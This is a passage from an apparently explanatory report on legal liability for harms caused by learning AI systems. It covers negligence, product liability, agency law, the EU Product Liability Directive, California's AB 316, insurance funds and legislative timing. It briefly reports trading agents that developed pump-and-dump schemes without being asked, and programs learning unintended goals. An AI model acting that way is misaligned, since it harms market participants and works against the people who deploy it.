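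A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. A note that the controller might not heat an empty flat in a frost could have led the property company to drain the pipes. But American law generally does not let a maker substitute a warning for a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted, and the neighbour would never have seen the note. Many states also require a maker to warn customers after the sale if it discovers a serious risk and can reach them. A company whose devices are online can reach its customers easily, so if it received reports of burst pipes in December, it could be liable for not warning them before January.

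The controller is a physical object, so it is clearly a product. Courts have been less sure about software that a company supplies online. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 sued the company behind an app that lets users talk with AI characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, without needing to decide whether the app had a goal. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

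The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it decided only that the claims could go ahead if the alleged facts were true. It would help someone suing over a pricing program, whose output is just a number. A recommendation program is harder to fit into the judge's distinction, because its design consists largely of rules for choosing which posts people see.

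### If the controller were an employee

If the property company had employed a caretaker instead of installing a controller, and the caretaker had turned off the heating in the empty flat to save money, the company would have been vicariously liable for the caretaker's negligence. It is not vicariously liable for a controller, so a company can reduce its liability by replacing a person with a program.

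A court could remove this advantage by asking whether the controller's conduct would have been negligent in a human caretaker. That would be a considerable change, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that an agent must consent to act for someone, and software cannot consent. The law also controls human agents through the threat of losing pay or being sued, which has no effect on software.

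If courts did treat the controller like an employee, its goal would matter more than it does anywhere else in this case. To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's act, American courts ask, among other things, whether the employee was acting at least partly for the employer's benefit. The controller was saving energy, which is what the company had bought it to do, so the comparison would favour the neighbour. Evidence that a program had learned some unrelated goal might help the company.

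The law on animal owners is another possible comparison. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them. The proposal compares a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a dangerous system that nobody controls to a wolf. The heating controller is closer to the Pomeranian. Under the traditional common-law rule, however, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was unusually dangerous. If courts applied that rule to software, the program's own records would matter more than experiments on other programs.

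### Workday as the employer's agent

The best-known American case on software and agency is *Mobley v. Workday*. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal discrimination laws that cover "any agent" of an employer.

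In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday but let the disparate impact claims continue. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever their purpose. She reasoned that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, and that its software took part in the decisions instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. She did not have to find that the software had any goal. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making the employers had automated and delegated.

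An agent normally acts under the control of the person it represents, which is hard to establish if employers can't see how the software ranks applicants. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employers could override a rejection, audit the results, switch off features or end the contract.

The agent in this case is Workday, a company, which acts through the program. The ruling concerns Workday's own liability as an agent, not vicarious liability. It depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, so it would not help the neighbour, whose negligence claim has no equivalent wording to rely on.

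Mobley's case has become very large but is still at an early stage. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts have held. The judge disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order of 6 March changed little. In June, according to the law firm FMG Law, the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on signs of disability such as gaps in employment. These rulings decide which claims can continue, and Mobley still has to prove that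 the software discriminated.

### Proving the cause and dividing the bill

The neighbour must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage, usually by showing that the damage would not have happened without it. This is simple for the missing frost rule, because an expert can add the rule, replay the January readings and see the heating come on.

Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when another person's deliberate act intervenes. The maker might argue that the controller's "decision" to leave the heating off came between the design and the flood in this way, but the controller is not a person, and the risk that it would leave the heating off is what made the design careless. Kim warns that describing AI as autonomous can obscure the link between human conduct and harm, and prefers to say that an AI system "mediates" harm that begins with people's decisions.

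Causation is harder to prove if the fault lies in the training and the policy is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Training involves chance, so a careful developer might have ended up with a dangerous program anyway. Suppose an expert retrains a controller 100 times under better conditions, and 40 of the resulting controllers still let the flat freeze. The probability that better training would have prevented the damage is then about 60%.

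Kim describes two ways to deal with such uncertainty. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the claimant recovers everything if the probability is above 50% and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays a share equal to the probability. In the table, the neighbour's loss is €20,000.

| Copies that still fail after better training | Chance that better training would have prevented the loss | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional liability |
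|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60% | €20,000 | €12,000 |
| 60 of 100 | 40% | €0 | €8,000 |

American courts normally use the all-or-nothing rule, with exceptions for some kinds of case. If a developer's programs often fail even after good training, the developer could escape every claim under that rule, even though its carelessness caused some of the losses. Either method requires the training code, the data and a copy of the policy, which the defendant usually holds. Kim therefore stresses that developers must document training and operation and claimants must be able to get the records.

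Several companies may have contributed to the harm. One firm might have written the learning software, another chosen the reward, and the property company selected an "economy" setting that halved the penalty for leaving a tenant cold. A court can divide responsibility among careless defendants, but each will blame the others, and the neighbour has to pay experts to answer them all. In some states, a claimant can collect the whole sum from one defendant, which must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. In other states, a claimant may lose the share owed by a bankrupt company.

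The companies can agree by contract which of them finally pays, but they cannot take away the neighbour's claim. A supplier whose component was not itself defective is usually liable only if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product. The judge in *Garcia* let a claim against Google continue on this theory.

### When the loss is only money

If the water from the frozen flat ruins a shop's stock, the shop can claim for the stock and normally for the profit it loses while closed. A café next door that stays dry but loses customers because the street is shut generally cannot recover anything under American negligence law, because its loss is purely financial. California's highest court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a huge gas leak drove thousands of people out of the area. Businesses that had lost income could not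 recover in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

Courts adopted the rule because financial losses can spread almost without limit. A benchmark that is wrong by one point affects every contract that uses it, whereas a burst pipe damages a few flats. Product liability has a similar restriction.

The rule excludes most of the harm in the pricing and trading experiments. A buyer who pays a supracompetitive price, or a company that pays too much on a benchmark contract, has lost only money. The developer usually owes these claimants no duty of care, so it may not matter how foreseeable the loss was or how easily the developer could have prevented it. They have to rely on statutes, and American statutes typically require an agreement between sellers or a guilty state of mind.

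Negligence law does sometimes compensate purely financial loss, especially when someone relies on careless information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, although the customer had lost only money. A pricing program makes no such statement to the buyers who pay the prices it offers.

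### Is existing law enough?

Kim thinks courts can apply the main concepts of tort law to AI, though some rules need gradual adjustment. People choose the data, the training method and the function that a system optimises, so they can reduce the risks. On this view, the difficulty is that many people share control, but courts have dealt with harms with multiple causes before. If lawmakers assume that nobody is in control, they may underestimate how much harm developers could prevent, and courts may wrongly find careless people not liable.

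The frozen flat supports Kim's argument. A court could decide the case on what the maker and the property company did, using the controller's goal only as evidence of what they should have expected. Kim is less convincing in treating a system's inability to break its programmed constraints as a sign of human control. The controller flooded the neighbour without breaking any constraint, so this kind of control helps only if someone has thought of the right one.

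Negligence also provides no remedy when everyone has been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. A neighbour flooded by a well-tested controller might recover nothing, but if a careless caretaker had caused the flood, the neighbour could recover from the caretaker's employer, even if the employer had been careful.

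Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI. The person may know less than the agent about what the agent is doing, the agent's authority may be unclear, or the agent may serve other interests. But he doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, so he argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

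Desai and Riedl also think that agency law applies only by analogy, but they are more optimistic about technical controls. They would use the law as a list of harms to prevent, then build the limits into software. For example, an AI agent can buy something online only if the seller's system accepts the order, so that system can refuse orders that look wrong. They oppose treating software as a legal person because its owners might then escape responsibility.

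Both articles are mainly about agents built on language models, and their concerns apply to some simpler systems more than others. Anyone can read the heating table, and a fixed minimum temperature would control the heating better than any incentive. A trading program based on a neural network is closer to what Kolt describes, because it can place and cancel thousands of orders before a person looks at the screen.

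Existing American law is mostly adequate for physical damage caused by a simple learning system, if someone has kept the records. It is much less adequate for financial harm. A company may owe nothing to the people its pricing program overcharged, even if it could have foreseen the overcharging and prevented it cheaply.

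## What should liability legislation say?

Legislators can close some gaps in existing law by changing what a victim has to prove. Under almost any rule, the victim must prove the harm and trace it to the defendant. In common-law countries, the only further requirement for strict liability is that the defendant could have foreseen that type of harm, according to Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*. Negligence also requires a breach of a duty of care.

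| Rule | What the victim must prove besides the harm and its cause | Does the system's goal matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for intentional wrongs | Somebody had the purpose that the law names | Yes, if the law looks for that purpose in the program |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty and left out a reasonable precaution | Only as evidence of what the defendant should have expected |
| Product liability | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Only as evidence that a safer design was possible |
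| Strict liability | At most, the type of harm was foreseeable | Hardly ever |
| Compensation fund | The loss is of a kind the fund covers | No |

### The same risk under two rules

Suppose each installation of a learning system has a 2% chance per year of causing €10,000 of harm, and a safety check costing €100 would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The check lowers the expected loss from €200 to €50. Because this €150 reduction is greater than the cost of the check, a firm that skips it is negligent under Judge Hand's formula.

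| Rule | Firm pays for the check | Firm expects to pay victims | Loss left with victims | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €0 | €200 | €0 |
| Negligence | €100 | €0 | €50 | €100 |
| Strict liability | €100 | €50 | €0 | €150 |

Both liability rules give the firm a reason to do the check. They differ in who bears the remaining €50. Under negligence, the victims bear it because the firm has done all that the law requires.

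That €50 also affects how many systems the firm installs. If each installation earns €120 a year before these costs, the firm makes €20 on each under negligence and will install the system wherever it can. But the check and the remaining harm together cost €150, so each installation costs more than it earns. Under strict liability the firm would lose €30 on each and would not install the system. The economist Steven Shavell published this argument in 1980. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask whether the firm should have used the system at all, but courts seldom do, because they would have to evaluate a whole line of business.

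Strict liability can also stop a firm from offering a system whose total benefits exceed its costs. If each installation gave other people €60 of benefits that the firm could not charge for, such as cleaner air, the total benefit would be €180 and the cost €150. The firm would still lose €30 per installation, so it would not offer the system. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that overusing strict liability upsets a balance built into existing law, holds back innovation and sidesteps the problem of foreseeability.

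But strict liability gives developers of learning systems a reason to find the cheapest precaution themselves, because they pay for every accident. The table doesn't show this advantage. It matters because developers decide how many winters to simulate and how finely to divide the temperature readings, and an outsider may never work out which of these choices was careless.

Neither negligence nor strict liability works if victims can't prove their cases. If they succeed only four times in ten, a firm that skips the check expects to pay €80, which is less than the check costs. Rules about evidence can therefore matter as much as the choice between the two.

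### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and changes the rules of evidence as well as the rules of liability. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.)

The Directive lists software as a product, which settles a long dispute. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour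 remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Suppose the heating controller leaves the factory with a policy that heats empty flats in cold weather, then unlearns this during a mild November. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. The maker of an online controller therefore couldn't use this defence. If the controller learned without a connection to the maker, the neighbour would have to argue that the defect was there from the start, because the design allowed the device to unlearn safe behaviour. The Directive's preamble supports that argument.

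The maker cannot exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it by blaming somebody else who contributed to the damage, such as a property company that chose an "economy" setting. The property company is not liable under the Directive merely for using the controller. But if it retrained the controller in a way that changed its performance or purpose and created a new hazard, then put it back into use, the company could count as a manufacturer too.

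### Proving a defect that nobody wrote

Under the Directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant when the evidence consists of several million network weights.

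The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court presumes the defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

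The neighbour below the frozen flat might not qualify for the presumption about complexity, and would hardly need it, because an expert can read the controller's whole table in an afternoon. The presumption would be more useful to somebody injured by a device whose policy is a neural network.

The Directive also removes a problem caused by chance in training. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 controllers still let the flat freeze after better training, so the neighbour could not show that carelessness had probably caused the €20,000 loss. A product liability claim depends instead on whether the controller the maker sold was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if careful training might have produced another one just as bad.

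But the Directive is less strict than it appears. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the draft "supposedly strict" and argued that its contrast with fault-based liability was fictional. Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, explains that courts applying the older law weighed a danger against the cost of preventing it, and generally held manufacturers liable only for leaving out proportionate safety measures. If courts read the new law the same way, they might find that a system with a remaining 0.5% risk is not defective, and the victims would then bear the €50, as they do under negligence.

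Manufacturers also keep a defence for undiscoverable defects. They must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when they released the product or while it remained under their control. It is not enough that the company itself didn't know about it. In a 1997 case about the older law, the EU's top court ruled that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court had described a study by a researcher in Manchuria that appeared only in Chinese in a local journal.

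The maker of the heating controller could not use this defence, because simulating one empty flat in January would have exposed the fault. A developer whose product learned the wrong goal would also struggle to call the problem undiscoverable, since researchers have published descriptions of the failure and ways to test for it. The defence might succeed if a harmful behaviour appeared only when two companies' products adapted to each other in a way nobody had studied.

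### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

A neighbour who owns the flat and lives in it can claim under the Directive for damage to the ceiling. The old law let people claim for property damage only above €500, and BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* describes the end of that threshold as a gain for consumers. The shopkeeper whose stock the water ruined and the property company cannot use the Directive, but both may still sue under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

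Classifying software as a product does not entitle people to compensation if they lose only money. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes but not for purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The same limit excludes buyers who overpay because of a pricing program and companies that lose money on a manipulated benchmark.

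Users of recommendation algorithms have a better chance of succeeding, because the Directive covers psychological illness. A claimant would have to prove a medically recognised condition, so a small shift in political opinion would not count. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so a court would have to separate a defect in the ranking system from harm caused by the posts, much as the judge did in the American case about AI characters.

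### National laws at the deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no publicly known progress.

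Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. By 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft and no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A country's delay in implementing the Directive matters to victims because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The claimant might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

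National laws will differ even after every country has implemented the Directive. It lets countries keep or introduce some exceptions to the defence for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for the presumption about complexity. The Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

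### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bringing fault-based claims. The Commission later withdrew it, and members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

According to Hacker's comparison of the two proposals, the second was wider in some respects. It covered claims against professional users and consumers as well as manufacturers. It could also have covered purely financial loss and violations of fundamental rights, because the claim itself would have come from national law. But it was narrower in that it applied only to AI systems, required fault and mainly changed procedure.

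Its main provision would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to prove the carelessness, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, probably including ordinary heating controllers, the court would also have had to find that the link between the carelessness and the output was excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

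This would have helped the shopkeeper with the ruined stock, who could have used the presumption against either the maker or the property company. It would have helped overcharged buyers much less. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by fault, but the main German provision on negligence generally does not. Even in France, buyers would have had to show that a seller was at fault for letting a program maximise its profit. That is hard when competition law allows each seller to set a high price independently, and a presumption about causation would not help them prove fault.

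Hacker wanted a single regulation instead of two directives. It would impose truly strict liability on high-risk systems that should not cause any harm, such as self-driving cars. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring, it would create only rebuttable presumptions. A pricing program is more like credit scoring, because every price costs the buyer something and only the part above the competitive level is a harm. Strict liability would work well for burst pipes, but it is a poor answer to supracompetitive prices because a court would have to calculate the competitive price in every case, which requires reliable information about costs.

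### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame.

Under AB 316, the maker of the heating controller could not defend itself by saying that the controller had decided to leave the heating off. That defence would probably have failed anyway, but the statute spares the neighbour from having to rebut it and prevents a court from wrongly accepting it. The statute doesn't create a duty to anybody, so it gives no new claim to people who overpaid because of a pricing program.

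AB 316 also leaves intact a developer's strongest argument, that nobody could have expected what the program learned. This is sensible, because removing that argument too would implicitly turn negligence into something close to strict liability.

### Federal bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A developer could be liable for designing a system carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

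The bill defines harm more broadly than the EU does, including financial injury and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. An overcharged buyer would therefore have suffered a harm the bill covers, but would still have to persuade a court that a program that earns its owner high profits is defectively designed. Someone suing over a recommendation algorithm could use the provision on behaviour if they could show how the algorithm had changed their own behaviour.

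Several proposals from 2026 focus on larger systems:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- Under Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, third parties could sue AI developers more easily, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
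- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would be irrelevant to most simple learning systems because they cannot hack. The CLAIM Act addresses a problem the neighbour has, which is the lack of a contract with the maker. A general duty of care could be the most useful of the three for financial harm, because American courts often reject claims for such harm when the defendant owed the victim no duty. But its usefulness depends on whom the duty protects and whether victims can sue for a breach.

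A federal law that overrides state laws could remove protection as well as add it. A House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". AB 316 applies both to people who develop AI and to those who only use it, so lawyers could argue about whether it targets development. A federal law that overrides state laws should therefore specify whether it affects ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

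Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, are preparing new bills that include company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

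### A duty to keep the training environment

A claimant who wants to know what goal a program had learned may need to retrain it under changed conditions. That requires the reward function, the training code, the data or simulator, and the random seed that fixed the chance events in training. An expert reconstructing the accident also needs the policy in use that day and a log of the program's inputs and actions.

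The EU's Directive does not fully provide for this. It requires a defendant to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its simulator or never logged anything has nothing to hand over. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But a claimant can generally sue under the Directive for up to ten years after the product's release, and most simple learning systems are not high-risk.

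A statute could require developers to keep the training environment and deployers to keep the logs for as long as victims can sue. If a company broke this duty, the court could presume that the missing records would have supported the claimant.

Storing the heating table would cost almost nothing. Its 480 numbers take up about two kilobytes, so ten years of daily copies would take up roughly seven megabytes. A trading firm, however, might have to keep large neural networks and years of market data. EU law already requires high-frequency traders to keep records of every order, including cancelled ones, but those records do not show why the program placed each order.

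Privacy is a more serious objection. A log from the heating controller shows when the tenant was out, and a burglar could use that information. The law could require such logs to stay on the device unless a court orders their release after an accident. Companies will also worry about their trade secrets, though the Directive already lets courts protect these.

A duty to keep test results could also discourage companies from testing, because a failed test is good evidence for a claimant. To prevent this, legislators would have to require certain tests or make the lack of a test count against a company at least as much as a failed one.

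### Insurance and compensation funds

Strict liability does not deter a firm that cannot pay the damages. Suppose a small developer has €20,000 and sells a product with a 1% chance of causing €1 million of harm. The expected harm is €10,000, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is €200. It has no financial reason to spend €1,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk.

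Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer covering the whole €1 million would have to charge at least €10,000 to a developer that skipped the precaution, and would charge much less to one that took it. It would also ensure that victims were paid. The EU's Directive does not require insurance, though the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030.

Insurers would need enough accident data to set a sensible price, and there is little for learning systems. Copies of the same learned policy also fail together. On the earlier figures, 10,000 unprotected heating controllers cause an average of €1 million of damage a year. But if all the damage comes in one severe winter every ten years, the insurer has to pay €10 million that winter. Small developers might be unable to get cover at any price, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban.

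Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes like those that protect customers when a bank fails. The AI industry would provide all or part of the money. The schemes would supplement the courts by paying people whose lawsuits had little or no chance of success because the harm was unforeseeable or the case too expensive or complex. The EU's Directive also lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, where nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

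A fund would compensate the neighbour when everybody took care and the ceiling still came down. But it could weaken deterrence. If 100 firms shared the fund's costs equally and one of them skipped the €100 check from the earlier example, expected harm would rise by €150, but that firm would pay only €1.50 of it. To prevent this, the fund would have to charge careless firms more or recover its payments from them, and both require somebody to investigate what went wrong.

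A fund for everybody who overpaid because of pricing software would be very expensive, and sellers could recover their contributions through higher prices. Funds are better suited to injuries and property damage.

### Punishing the program itself

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will have to impose sanctions on AI agents as well as on people. Without such sanctions, they say, the law would be like one that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee. A company cannot watch everything its agents do, and a capable agent may know about a harmful plan when no human does.

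One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its owners. The AIs in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid incurring damages and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

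Arbel and colleagues' proposal depends on AIs having goals more than any other proposal here does, because an agent will not respond to a sanction if it has no stable goal or cannot connect the sanction with its own conduct. They say the proposal does not depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

The heating controller would not detect that its A-corp had lost a lawsuit. It would respond only if the damages were included in its reward, and even then a judgment two years away would have almost no effect. A policy that was no longer being updated would not respond at all. The designer could prevent the damage much more easily by penalising frozen flats during training.

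Arbel and colleagues mention trading agents that, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump schemes, which involve pushing a price up before selling. If such an agent is a simple learner, a fine could affect it only by changing its reward, so somebody at the firm would still have to act. The selection effect could work even on programs that understand nothing, because an A-corp that kept paying damages would run out of money. But ordinary companies already fail for that reason, and the effect comes only after victims have been harmed.

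A-corps, like small developers, may also have too little money to compensate victims. Owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so in other cases victims could collect no more than the A-corp owned. An owner could place a risky trading program in its own A-corp with very little money. Any law creating A-corps would need to require minimum assets or insurance.

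### Which systems should the law cover?

Legislators often define AI by its autonomy. The EU's AI Act defines it as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". AB 316 uses similar wording. The heating controller probably meets both definitions, because it learned its policy and acts every hour without human approval.

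A stricter definition, covering only systems that make plans or set their own intermediate goals, would exclude the 480-number table and most of the pricing programs in the experiments. If the definition were looser and covered any software that acts without a person's approval, it would include old-fashioned thermostats, lifts and automatic spreadsheets.

How much a broad definition matters depends on what the statute does. It does little harm in AB 316, which only removes a defence that a spreadsheet maker would be unlikely to use. The AI LEAD Act's definition is at least as broad and covers software that does not learn. Because that bill creates new liability, including for financial injury, its broad definition could cost defendants much more.

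Defining the systems by their goals would be worse. Experts would have to choose which goals to test and build a simulation before anybody knew whether the statute applied. The result could also depend on which test they used, since a frozen policy can score highly on a measure of goal-directedness but fail a test of whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

Lerch argues that only a system's behaviour matters for liability, as long as the law does not hold systems themselves responsible. If a program's knowledge of right and wrong could count against its owner, programmers would have a reason to leave that knowledge out. Lerch also suggests that courts may demand more from hand-written rules, which a programmer can make correct, than from machine learning, which only approximates the right answer. Companies might then prefer learned systems because they would be held to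 a lower standard. For the heating controller, a court could avoid creating this incentive by asking why the maker had not added a hand-written minimum temperature to the learned policy.

Legislation on physical damage may work best without a definition. A hand-written rule that turned off the heating whenever the tenant left would ruin the same ceiling, and the neighbour would deserve the same compensation. The EU's Directive takes this approach by covering software in general, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

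A duty to keep training records does need a definition of the systems it covers, because only systems that have learned have a training environment to record. The duty could apply when feedback or data, rather than a rule somebody wrote, determined how the software responds to a situation. That would cover the heating table, a learned pricing policy and a neural network that trades shares, whether or not they can plan. It would also cover a spam filter, so legislators should limit the duty to uses in which a mistake could cause substantial harm.

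## When should legislatures act?

A legislature that acts on learning systems now has to rely largely on simulations, but if it waits for proof from real markets, the harm may already be done and the software hard to remove. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who described it in a 1980 book. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify a change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

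Pricing software could become harder to regulate as more petrol stations adopt it. While only a few stations are trying it, a rule on how it may learn would cost their owners little. Once every chain has bought it and moved the staff who used to set prices to other work, the same rule would cost far more, and the chains would lobby against it.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and controlling how entrenched a technology becomes. According to Genus and Stirling, he also thought experience of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they had any experience of the new technology. Experiments on a table of 480 numbers could provide that kind of experience, if larger systems fail in similar ways.

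The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators coped well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They had more trouble when the harm came about in a new way. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. Regulators also struggled with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies that are hard to define, which the article says include AI.

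The frozen flat is an easy case by these standards, because everyone knows that frost can burst pipes. Pricing programs are harder, because they cause a familiar harm without the agreement that competition law targets. Recommendation algorithms are harder still, because any harm depends on how millions of users react.

### The value of waiting, with numbers

Economists sometimes treat a new law as an investment. The cost of drafting it, debating it and preparing to comply with it is lost if the law turns out to be useless, so it can pay to wait for better information. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues that favours delay under four conditions:

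- The legislature cannot recover the cost of making the law.
- Uncertainty is shrinking.
- The rule will become more valuable over time.
- Its immediate benefits are small.

Suppose a legislature is considering a new liability rule. If the danger isn't real, the rule wastes 10 (in millions of euros, say) on unnecessary checks and abandoned products. If the danger is real, a year's delay allows 6 of harm. After that year the legislature will know the truth, and will pass the rule only if people need it. It should act now if the expected harm from delay is greater than the expected waste:

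p × D > (1 − p) × K, or in other words p > K / (K + D)

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- D is the harm that a year's delay allows if it is, here 6.
- K is what the rule costs if it is needless, here 10.

The legislature should act now if the danger is more than 10 / 16, or 62.5%, likely. At 50%, the expected loss is 5 from acting now and 3 from waiting, so the legislature should wait. At 70%, the expected loss is 3 from acting now and 4.2 from waiting, so it should act.

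If the legislature can repeal the rule easily, so that a mistake costs 2 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2 / 8, or 25%. The table adds two other rules, also with invented costs.

| Rule | Cost if needless | Cost of a year's delay if the danger is real | Act now if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on learning pricing software | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| New liability that is hard to repeal | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |
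| The same liability, easy to repeal | 2 | 6 | 25% |
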